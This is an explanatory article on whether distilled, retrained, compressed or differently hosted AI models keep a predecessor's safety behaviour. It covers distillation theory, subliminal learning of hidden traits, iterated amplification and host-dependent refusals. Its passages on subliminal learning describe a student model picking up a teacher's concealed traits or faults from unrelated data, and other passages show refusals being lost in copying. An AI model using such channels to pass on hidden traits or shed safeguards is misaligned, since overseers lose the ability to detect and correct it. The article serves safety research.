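# Does a distilled AI model keep its predecessor's behaviour? Exact copies, hybrids and the safety properties that are lost

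## Exact copies, hybrids and training one model on another

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, using examples the teacher supplies. Developers distil their largest models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Some companies also distil models they do not own, often against the owner's terms of use, to get abilities without paying to develop them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), a paper from an association of large AI developers, warns that such copying can reproduce a model's core abilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". The brief reports no test of a distilled model, and the Forum's members have a commercial interest in stopping the practice. Experiments are needed to show whether a student inherits its teacher's refusals, habits and faults along with its skills. The student might behave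 like a copy of the teacher, or like a hybrid shaped partly by the teacher and partly by its own earlier training.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, a computer draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Everything a model does, from writing code to declining a request, depends on which tokens it makes likely.

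Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the model predicts a huge body of text well, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model has learned language and facts but doesn't consistently respond to questions by answering them. Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example prompts with answers, often written by another model, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. Many developers then use preference training, which shows the model pairs of a better and a worse answer. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own complete answers, called rollouts. Each rollout receives a score, and training makes high-scoring rollouts more likely.

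Refusal examples can be a small part of a model's training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused the training recipe of OLMo 3, an openly documented model, with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in that mix, contributes 10,957 of the SFT examples, or about 0.5%. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that refusal examples usually need to make up about 5% of the training data, which is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

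Most of the drop in OLMo 3's unsafe answers came at SFT. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared twelve released versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, taken from successive stages of training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, and the version for ordinary conversation did so 3.0% of the time after SFT. Preference training raised that rate, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 3.9%. On another test, AILuminate, the same version's rate rose from 4.8% after SFT to 9.8% at the end of training. A version that reasons at length before answering finished with higher rates on both tests. The versions differ in both data and training method, so these figures can't separate the effects of the two.

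Safety behaviour can also begin in pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular safety reflections to pretraining and tested the base models before any fine-tuning. The attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, fell from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a variant of the method. Most models, though, learn to refuse later, from a fairly small number of examples made for that purpose. A student that starts from an ordinary base model and is trained only on its teacher's solutions to mathematics problems never sees those examples.

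### Distillation step by step

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They proposed treating a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of which weights produce it. On that view, a network of a different size can hold the same knowledge, which is found in the probabilities the teacher assigns to all the possible answers, including the wrong ones. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. The ratio between the two gives some information about how the classifier generalises.

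To see what a student can learn from one token, suppose the text so far is "My favourite animal is the" and only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from soft labels | Push from the hard label "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| cat | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| owl | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 | −0.05 |

The push is the target probability minus the student's probability. It gives the direction and relative size of the change one training step makes to the token's score.

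In hard-label distillation, the student is trained only on text the teacher generated. If the teacher generated "dog", the target is 1 for "dog" and 0 for everything else, so training lowers the student's probability for "owl" even though the teacher's is four times as high. This can average out over many examples. When the teacher draws its tokens at random from its own probabilities, "owl" appears in a fifth of the texts, and the average update matches the soft-label column. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, says the same holds for whole sequences. Training on sampled text leads to the same objective as training on the full probabilities, but it takes more text.

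The way the teacher picks its words therefore matters. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), Kim and Rush worked out hard-label distillation for translation models. The teacher runs beam search, which looks for the most probable complete sentence, and the student trains on the resulting sentences as if they were ordinary data. In the example above, beam search would write "dog" every time and the student would never see "owl". Distillation between companies still commonly uses hard labels, because an outsider can usually collect a model's text but not its probabilities.

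Soft-label distillation uses the whole column of teacher probabilities. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{KL}(p_T \| p_S) = \sum_i p_T(i)\,\log\frac{p_T(i)}{p_S(i)}$$

Here $p_T(i)$ and $p_S(i)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give token $i$. For the animals, the sum is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.35) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05), or about 0.14. It is zero only when the two columns match. Training averages this quantity over every position in a set of texts. Hinton and colleagues also raised a setting called the temperature, which flattens the probabilities so that unlikely answers count for more. A temperature of 2 would turn the teacher's 50, 30 and 20% into roughly 42, 32 and 26%.

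In their experiments with handwritten digits, the teacher network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when it trained on the correct answers alone, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft labels. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised most of the 3s in the test, and got 98.6% of them right after the researchers adjusted one number that set its overall tendency to answer "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits. Later work on language models found a related but stranger effect, subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait.

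The KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping teacher and student in the formula changes which differences are penalised most. The formula above is the forward KL. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) describes it as mode-covering, because it penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher gives high probability. The reverse KL is mode-seeking, because it penalises a student for giving high probability to anything the teacher gives low probability. If the student in the example drops owls altogether and splits their share between dogs and cats in proportion, the forward KL becomes infinite, while the reverse KL is only 0.22. The forward KL therefore heavily penalises a student for leaving out a behaviour that the teacher shows now and then, while the reverse KL does so only lightly, which matters if the behaviour is an occasional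 refusal.

Training a student on a fixed set of texts, with either hard or soft labels, has a weakness that *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) tries to fix. The student trains on text that the teacher or a human wrote, but in use it continues its own text. An early mistake puts it in a position that its training never covered, and more mistakes follow. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions where a novice gets stuck.

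In on-policy distillation, the student writes the rollout instead of the teacher. The teacher computes its own probabilities at each token, and training moves the student towards them. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. On average, the students improved 2.1 times as much as with older methods on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic reasoning. Thinking Machines, which uses the reverse KL to train the student, gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens where the reasoning went wrong, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

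On-policy distillation also takes less compute than reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 developers, quoted by Thinking Machines, reported that it reached 74.4% on a mathematics test with 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920. By 2026 it had become "a core technique" in the later stages of training, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, which also found that it works only if the student and teacher have compatible patterns of thinking and the teacher can teach the student something new. The teacher can correct only what the student writes, so the method can't encourage a behaviour that the student never begins. Thinking Machines therefore starts with ordinary SFT, which can make new tokens likely, and then refines the result on-policy.

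### Clones, proxies and edited wolves

Biologists have argued over copies and hybrids of extinct animals. In 2016, the Species Survival Commission (SSC) of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) published its *Guiding Principles on Creating Proxies of Extinct Species for Conservation Benefit*. In it, a proxy is a substitute that stands for the extinct form in some respect, such as its appearance, behaviour or ecological role. The commission chose "proxy" over "facsimile", which would imply an exact copy.

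The commission recognises three ways to make a proxy for an extinct species. Breeders can select living relatives for ancestral traits, as they have done with cattle that resemble the extinct aurochs. Scientists can clone an animal from preserved cells by placing a cell's nucleus in an emptied egg from a related species and implanting the embryo in a surrogate mother. They can also read the extinct animal's DNA from its remains and edit a living relative's cells to match parts of it. The commission thinks none of these methods produces a faithful replica.

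Cloning comes closest to making an exact copy of an extinct animal. In 2003 scientists cloned a bucardo, or Pyrenean ibex, an extinct wild goat. One kid was born alive but died within minutes. Even a healthy clone would have differed from its donor. Its DNA outside the nucleus would have come from the species that supplied the egg, and its gut microbes might have too. It would also have grown up with no bucardo to learn from. Gene-edited animals are further from exact copies. The IUCN SSC calls them hybrids and warns that their traits may be hard to predict.

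The best-known edited animals come from the company Colossal Biosciences, which announced in April 2025 that it had brought back the dire wolf, a species that died out about 12,000 years ago. Colossal had made 20 changes in 14 genes of a grey wolf cell. In FIU News' *Beyond de-extinction and dire wolves, gene editing can help today's endangered species* (2025), the legal scholar Alex Erwin notes that the two species differ at more than 12 million base pairs of DNA. The company accepts that its animals are not perfect copies but defends them as "functional de-extinction", arguing that what counts is that they look and act like dire wolves.

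Specialists rejected the claim on that ground too. In *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025), the IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, the world's main body of experts on wild dogs and wolves, wrote that the three animals are neither dire wolves nor proxies of them. The group noted that grey wolves and dire wolves differ in thousands of genes, and that little can be known about the behaviour of an extinct animal. It also saw no evidence that the three animals differ visibly from grey wolves or resemble dire wolves. Showing that they function like dire wolves would require measuring both, which is impossible because dire wolves are extinct.

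The comparison with cloned animals fails for AI models in two ways. The first is that a model can be copied perfectly, because its weights are numbers in a file. An exact copy, or clone, has the same weights as the original. Unlike a cloned animal, it has no upbringing of its own, so it gives the same probabilities for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Products with the same weights can still behave differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Anyone who compares a model with its successor has to know whether a refusal comes from the weights or from a filter around them. Developers also compress, retrain and merge weights, and the results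 are no longer exact copies.

The second difference is that the teacher model is usually still available. Researchers can put the same thousand questions to teacher and student and count how often their answers match. They can't make this kind of comparison with the original dire wolf because it is extinct.

A student trained on a teacher's outputs is the hybrid case. It starts with weights from its own pretraining, as Colossal's animals started with a grey wolf's genome, and distillation moves its behaviour part of the way towards the teacher's. Colossal chose each of its edits, but distillation adjusts millions or billions of weights at once, and the engineers choose the training texts without choosing which traits the student picks up. A model can also have several partial teachers. Anthropic's card lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training sources for its two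 products.

### What can happen to a trait

A trait is any measurable tendency of a model, such as refusing harmful requests or naming owls as a favourite animal. Distillation can leave a teacher's trait kept, lost or altered in the student, and the student can also acquire new traits. A trait is kept if the student shows it about as strongly as the teacher, and lost if only the teacher has it. An altered trait appears in the student in a different form, for example when the student refuses the harmful requests that its teacher refused but also refuses many harmless ones. *Beyond Safe Data* describes a harmless request being refused by a model called SafeLM, which declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because it judged the style inappropriate. A newly acquired trait is absent in the teacher and comes from the student's own pretraining, from other data or from the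 distillation itself.

Many cases fall between kept and lost, and the transfer ratio puts a number on them:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{change in the student's trait}}{\text{change in the teacher's trait}}$$

Suppose safety training raises a teacher's refusal rate on harmful requests from 20% to 90%, a change of 70 percentage points, and distillation raises a student's rate from 30% to 51%, a change of 21 points. The transfer ratio is the student's change divided by the teacher's, which is 21/70, or 0.3. Comparing only the final rates, 51% and 90%, would put the transfer at more than half, because it would include the caution the student already had before distillation. A ratio of 0 means no transfer and 1 means full transfer. The ratio is negative if distillation from a more cautious teacher makes the student less cautious. If the student's rate had fallen from 30% to 16%, for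 example, the ratio would be −0.2.

The same arithmetic fits real data. Hinton and colleagues distilled an ensemble of ten speech-recognition networks into one network. A single network trained in the normal way classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, the ensemble 61.1% and the distilled network 60.8%. The distilled network kept 1.9 points of the ensemble's 2.2-point advantage, a ratio of 0.86.

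The ratio is reliable only if both changes are measured accurately. If the teacher's trait moved by 2 points, a 1-point error in measuring the student shifts the ratio by 0.5. The student's baseline also matters, since training on any teacher's text may change how often a model refuses. A sound experiment therefore includes a second student, trained on outputs from the same teacher without the trait. The effect is the difference between the two students.

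## What theory predicts a student will inherit

Theory can help predict what a student will do on inputs that its distillation didn't cover. One argument predicts a hybrid, because the student keeps the behaviour it started with where the training inputs carry no information about the teacher. A theorem about students that share the teacher's starting weights implies instead that imitating the teacher on almost any inputs, even random noise, moves the student closer to the teacher. A model with only two weights shows how both can be true.

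### A student with two weights

Suppose a model takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The teacher's weights are (3, 5) and the student's start at (0, 1). The student learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With squared error, each weight in this model changes in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input.

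If every training input lies along the first axis, like (1, 0) or (2, 0), then $x_2$ is always 0 and the second weight never changes. The student ends at (3, 1), a hybrid of the teacher's first weight and its own original second weight. It matches the teacher on every training input, and testing it on any other input along that axis would reveal no difference. But on the input (0, 1), the teacher outputs 5 and the student still outputs 1.

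The training data don't fully determine the student's weights, a problem called underdetermination. Weights of (3, 5), (3, 1) and (3, −100) all fit the data equally well, and the student's starting point determines which of them it reaches.

Now suppose the only training input is (1, 1). The teacher outputs 8 and the student at first outputs 1. Both weights get the same input, so training raises them equally until they add up to 8, and the student ends at (3.5, 4.5). Its second weight has moved most of the way to the teacher's 5, although no training input tested that weight alone. Many other pairs add up to 8, such as (8, 0), but gradient descent reaches the pair closest to where the student began.

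| Training inputs | Student's final weights | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) | Output on (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| (1, 1) | (3.5, 4.5) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (3, 5) | 3 | 5 | −3 |
| Teacher, for comparison | (3, 5) | 3 | 5 | −3 |

The last column shows that distillation can destroy existing agreement. The student agreed with the teacher on (4, −3) before training, but no longer does after training on (1, 0) or (1, 1).

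The same rule holds for linear models of any size. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves that the gradient lies in the span of the training inputs, which is the set of directions you can get by adding and scaling them, so training can't change the student in any other direction. If there are at least as many examples as input dimensions, the examples almost surely span the whole input space, and the student recovers the teacher's weights.

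The example helps frame the question about safety, although language models are not linear and a single weight usually affects many kinds of answer. If the first axis stands for mathematics problems and the second for harmful requests, a student that trains only on its teacher's mathematics could end up like (3, 1), matching the teacher on mathematics but keeping its own earlier response to harmful requests. If the same weights handle both, it could end up more like (3.5, 4.5). A developer can't predict which will happen from underdetermination alone.

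### When the student starts from the teacher's weights

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that students could pick up a teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers, and proves a theorem that may help explain this. In the theorem, teacher and student begin as the same model. Further training changes the teacher, and the student learns to imitate the changed version.

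The theorem is easiest to derive for squared error. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\Delta$ the change that produced the teacher, whose weights are $\theta_0 + \Delta$. If the teacher in the example also began at (0, 1), then $\Delta$ is (3, 4). Let $J$ be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes for a tiny change in each weight. When $\Delta$ is small, the difference between the teacher's outputs and the student's is approximately $J\Delta$.

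The student's error is half the squared length of that difference. One step of gradient descent, with a step size $\alpha$, changes the student's weights by

$$\text{step} = \alpha J^{\top}\big(f(\theta_0+\Delta) - f(\theta_0)\big) \approx \alpha J^{\top}J\Delta$$

where $f$ gives the model's outputs. To see whether this step goes towards the teacher, take its inner product with $\Delta$: multiply the matching entries and add the results. A positive total means that the two changes point in broadly the same direction. Here the total is

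$$\Delta \cdot \text{step} \approx \alpha\,\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = \alpha\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2$$

Because a squared length can't be negative, the step either has a component towards the teacher or is at a right angle to the teacher's change. The derivation holds for any training inputs, because the inputs affect only $J$.

In the two-weight model, $J$ is the training input. For the input (1, 1), $J\Delta$ is 3 + 4 = 7. A step size of 0.1 moves the student by (0.7, 0.7), and the inner product of this movement with $\Delta$ = (3, 4) is 4.9, or 0.1 × 7². For the input (4, −3), $J\Delta$ is 12 − 12 = 0. Teacher and student already agree on that input, so there is no error to correct and the student doesn't move.

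Averaging over many inputs gives a step proportional to the average of $J^{\top}J$, multiplied by $\Delta$. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, derives this form and extends it to soft labels. The extension adds a matrix between $J^{\top}$ and $J$, but the inner product still can't be negative.

The published theorem has these conditions:

- The teacher and student start with identical weights.
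- The teacher takes one step of gradient descent on a loss of its own, such as its error in predicting text that praises owls.
- The student takes one step of gradient descent to match the teacher's outputs, using squared error or soft-label cross-entropy. The inputs can come from any source.

If the teacher's step was small enough, the student's step lowers the student's loss on the teacher's original objective, unless the two steps are at right angles. This follows from the inner product of the two steps. The teacher moved in the direction that lowers its loss fastest, and any sufficiently small step with a component in that direction also lowers the loss. A student that imitates the owl-loving teacher on unrelated inputs therefore gets slightly better at predicting praise of owls.

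The result is compatible with underdetermination. When the training inputs lie along the first axis, the student moves from (0, 1) to (3, 1). Its distance from the teacher falls from 5 to 4, so it has moved towards the teacher, as the theorem requires, even though its second weight hasn't changed. The theorem concerns the direction in which the weights move as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that the student will inherit the particular behaviour a safety test measures.

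It also doesn't guarantee that the student keeps behaviour that the teacher's extra training left unchanged. For example, the teacher's output on the input (4, −3) was −3 both before and after its extra training, but a student trained on (1, 1) ends up with 0.5. In the same way, a student could lose refusals that it and the teacher both had from their common starting point, even while it gets closer to the teacher overall.

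### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem covers one small step, but real distillation takes thousands, and even one step can be too large. With the input (1, 1) and a step size of 1.2, the student jumps from (0, 1) to (8.4, 9.4). It moves in the right direction but overshoots, so its distance from the teacher grows from 5 to about 7.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tracked a small image network throughout training, using a set-up from Cloud and colleagues. The network had one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student never trained on a digit, but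 over 100 runs it classified an average of 55% of test digits correctly, with a range of 26% to 76%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

At each step, the researchers compared the student's update with the update that would have reduced its digit errors fastest. The two updates had a positive inner product on 78% of steps. Their agreement was very weak, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Yet this weak agreement accounted for almost all of what the student learned about digits. When the researchers removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still matched the spare outputs about as well as before.

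*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this slow build-up. It splits each step's effect into disturbances and a part that always helps, which has the same form as $J^{\top}J$. The disturbances arise because the Jacobian changes during training and the teacher also learned from many other examples. If they average out to zero, the helpful part accumulates. This assumption is plausible for networks whose Jacobian changes slowly, and the 78% figure fits it, but the explanation is weaker than the guarantee for a single step.

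How far the teacher has moved also matters. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained teachers at different learning rates. They found that students did better at first as their teachers learned more, then worse once the teachers had moved so far that $J\Delta$ no longer approximated the difference in outputs well. Heavy retraining before distillation may therefore take a model well outside the range where the derivation holds.

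Identical starting weights are the condition that distillation between companies is least likely to meet. Without them, the difference between the two models' outputs reflects every difference between the models, and the change $\Delta$ from the teacher's latest training may be a small part of it. The models' Jacobians also differ. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so weights in the same position can have unrelated effects.

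Results from experiments with digits differ on how strict this condition is. Li and colleagues' students reached 75% accuracy with the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% with different ones, and they call shared weights a strict prerequisite. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, found that students could learn the digits even when all their hidden layers were randomly reset, as long as their output layers matched the teacher's and there were enough spare outputs. Resetting the layer that produces the digit answers left accuracy at chance. The two findings are consistent if only the output layers have to match, since completely different starting weights change those layers too.

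Brockers and colleagues also found that identical starting weights aren't always enough for transfer. As they widened the last hidden layer, student accuracy first rose and then collapsed. The output layers of teacher and student had diverged during training. Language models can transfer behaviour without shared starting weights, though Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found this transfer much weaker in Pythia, a family of small open models.

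The proof also assumes that the student trains on the teacher's full outputs by plain gradient descent. Developers often use hard labels instead, which add random noise to each step. They may filter the text, which also changes the average step, and they usually train with methods such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. These changes don't necessarily prevent transfer. Tang and colleagues observed it under both Adam and plain gradient descent. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a trait will survive these changes.

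### How much of a trait gets through

A guarantee that the student doesn't move away from the teacher is compatible with no transfer at all, and with nearly full transfer. The size depends on how much of $\Delta$ affects the outputs that the student trains on. Zhang and Chen give a formula for the part of the teacher's change that a student can recover. Without its small stabilising term, it is

$$\Delta_{\text{recoverable}} = J^{\top}(JJ^{\top})^{-1}J\Delta$$

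If the training input is (1, 1) and the teacher's weights change by (3, 4), the student's weights change by (3.5, 3.5), from (0, 1) to (3.5, 4.5). If the trait is the output on (0, 1), the student's output rises by 3.5 and the teacher's by 4, so the transfer ratio is 0.875. With the training input (1, 0), the ratio for the same trait is 0.

The researchers tested the idea on networks that classified both digits and clothing. They retrained each teacher to confuse trousers with sandals while keeping its digit training correct. Each student started as a copy of the network before this retraining and learned to match only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. The original networks never confused trousers with sandals, so the transfer ratio is the student's rate of confusion divided by the teacher's.

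In two convolutional networks, a common design for images, the ratio was effectively zero. In a small network with one hidden layer it averaged 0.41, and it was lower in wider versions. In a quantum neural network, which processes its inputs with a quantum circuit, it was 0.95. All of these students met the theorem's condition of a shared start, so that condition alone is a poor predictor of the result. The result depended heavily on how much the two tasks relied on the same weights.

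The choice of inputs matters for the same reason. Li and colleagues found that random noise transferred more skill at recognising digits than real images of digits did. They attribute this to noise activating more of the network, so that more of the teacher's change affects the outputs. Extra outputs help in a similar way, because each one can add a row to $J$ and fix another direction. In their experiments, the student's accuracy rose sharply with the number of extra outputs, then levelled off between five and ten.

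To predict the transfer before training a student, Madl proposes measuring the cosine between the student's first step and the teacher's change. In small digit networks, this cosine had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the eventual transfer. It was not reliable for language models. Some preferences passed through the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for tokens, even between models with different starting weights. A low cosine could therefore be falsely reassuring. The theorem doesn't settle how traits pass between large language models either. According to Nature Asia's account of the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the researchers describe the mechanism as unclear.

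### Iterated distillation and amplification

Some plans for safe AI depend on distillation preserving more than skill. The best known is iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop training from human feedback. It begins with a person and a weak model that imitates that person. In amplification, the person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts, giving the parts to many copies of the model and combining their answers. The group can do more than the person alone, but it is slow and expensive. In distillation, developers train a new model to give the group's answers directly. The person then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats:

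$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n))$$

Here $H$ is the person and $A_n$ is the model after $n$ rounds. According to Ajeya Cotra's 2018 explanation, the proposal requires both amplification and distillation to preserve alignment, which here means roughly that the system keeps trying to do what the person wants. It also requires that at least some people can reach very high levels of ability by repeating the process.

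Small losses could add up. If each distillation kept 95% of a trait and nothing restored the rest, only 36% would remain after 20 rounds. The person takes part in every round and may correct some of the loss, but only if the loss shows in the answers.

The shared-weights theorem offers little support for the assumption, because it applies to a teacher that is the student's own starting model after a small change. In Christiano's scheme the teacher is a person working with many copies of a model, and no small change to the student's weights corresponds to that. The underdetermination argument still applies in full, since a new model can reproduce the group's answers on every training question and behave differently elsewhere. Subliminal learning is a further risk because the copies write part of the text that the next model learns from. If that model has the same starting weights, it might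 acquire their hidden faults even if the person approves only harmless answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the proposal, raised a closely related objection in 2018. He argued that training can reward a model for doing some task X, but safety requires a model that does only X, without harmful extra behaviour that is hard to detect in its answers. He also doubted that a large group of inexact imitations would keep the good intentions of the person they imitate.

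Christiano accepted that ordinary training controls average behaviour but can leave rare, disastrous failures. In a 2018 essay on worst-case performance, he discussed three possible remedies: searching for inputs that make the model fail and training on them, examining its internal workings, and proving limits on what it can do. He also expected the amplified group to be more capable than the model it trains, which should help the group find such failures.

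In the two-weight example, a successful search would find the input (0, 1), and training on it along with (1, 0) would give the student both of the teacher's weights. A language model has billions of weights and far more possible inputs than anyone can test. The search would have to find the inputs on which a harmful difference appears, and the group would also have to recognise the bad answers. Early experiments by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in 2018 did not test this. They applied the method to five algorithmic problems with known correct answers, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The models learned to solve them, which supported the claim that ability can grow through repeated rounds but did not show whether alignment would survive.

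## Copies made from the weights: compressed, retrained and merged models

Anyone who has a model's weights can make a successor without distillation by copying the weights to another computer, compressing them, training them further or averaging them with another model's weights. Each method starts with the predecessor's weights, and therefore with its behaviour, including its refusals, so testing before and after shows what the change did. Copying alone should change nothing, but a model with the same weights can behave differently depending on who runs it.

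### The same weights on different hosts

Companies that host models for other people process many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and this can change the result because a computer rounds after each addition. For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits would get 1000 from (1000 + 4) + 4, because it would round 1004 down both times, but it would get 1010 from 1000 + (4 + 4), because it would round 1008 up.

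Such small differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that sent a Qwen3 model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting that always selects the most probable token. The model still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers kept the order of the additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses matched.

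Rounding can also change whether a model refuses a borderline prompt. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran the same prompts through three small models under different batch conditions. The automatic scores changed on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ability questions, but many of these changes were only refusals in different words. Kadadekar read 63 of the flagged cases and found 17 real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16% for the full set. In a larger test of 15 models, the rate of change ranged from 0% to 2.39%, and safety answers were about as stable as the others. More answers changed from compliance to refusal (159) than from refusal to compliance (81). Batching adds a little noise to a refusal test, but it didn't consistently make the models less safe.

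*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) measured how attaching an image to a request changes refusals, using the same Gemma 3 weights on two serving systems (all the software that runs a model). The results agreed to within 10 percentage points in every condition. This is weak evidence that the two systems behave alike, because the image shifted this model's refusals by only about 7 points.

Much larger differences appear between commercial hosts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check whether a host is really running the published weights. They collect answers to the same prompts from the host and from the official weights, then calculate a distance:

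$$\text{distance} = \bar{k}(P,P) + \bar{k}(Q,Q) - 2\,\bar{k}(P,Q)$$

Here $P$ stands for the official weights and $Q$ for the host, and $\bar{k}$ is the average share of positions at which two answers have the same character. Suppose that, on average, two official answers match at 20% of positions, two host answers match at 21%, and an official answer and a host answer match at 19%. The distance is then 0.20 + 0.21 − 2 × 0.19 = 0.03. If the host runs the same model in the same way, the distance should be close to zero.

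In summer 2024 researchers tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was 0.03 away from the original, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The test can't identify the cause, which may be compression, a hidden watermark in the text or a software error.

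Later cases show that the causes can be ordinary. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition. Six of eleven hosts had a median score of 93.3%, while Microsoft's Azure had 80%. Azure was running old software that did not apply the setting for longer reasoning, and its score rose to 93.3% after an update.

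The way a host formats the prompt can matter even more. In a test on Moonshot AI's own service, the Chinese company's Kimi K2 model made 1,286 successful tool calls. A tool call is a model's request to use another program, such as a search engine. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports only 218 successful calls when the published weights were run with vLLM, a popular program for serving models. The main fault was a missing marker that tells the model to begin its reply. Without it, the model often continued the user's text. Formatting fixes raised the number to about 1,000. Part of the remaining gap came from a safeguard on Moonshot's service that stops the model from calling tools the user hasn't offered. That safeguard is outside the weights, so a copy doesn't include it.

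Moonshot has since found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the odd test scores to wrong settings for choosing tokens. Developers' own services also have faults. InfoQ (2025) reports that a routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, and that a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

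Some low scores come from hosting faults rather than the model's behaviour. According to The Decoder, the model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on a science test at some hosts and below 40% at others. Epoch AI, the research group that ran the test, found that some hosts had rejected requests because of traffic limits or returned empty or unfinished answers, and it counted these errors as failures. In a safety test, the same faults could make a model look safer, because an empty reply to a harmful request contains nothing harmful. A researcher who tests a predecessor on one host and its successor on another could easily mistake a hosting fault for a lost or newly acquired trait.

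### Quantization and pruning

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers usually publish weights with 16 bits each, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. With 4 bits per weight it takes up about 35, but every weight in a group must then take one of the same 16 values. If the allowed values were 0.25 apart, quantization would turn weights of 0.31, −0.40 and 0.07 into 0.25, −0.50 and 0. Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant by setting them to zero. A simple rule might remove every weight between −0.1 and 0.1, which would leave the first two weights unchanged and remove the third.

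Both methods change the model's probabilities without any new training examples. In theory, the damage could affect all of the model's behaviour equally, but refusals are more vulnerable if they depend on a few weights or if the model only narrowly prefers refusing to answering. Kadadekar reviews earlier studies, which found that pruning can damage safety while leaving other abilities mostly intact, and that compression can change safety in ways that ordinary tests of ability don't reveal.

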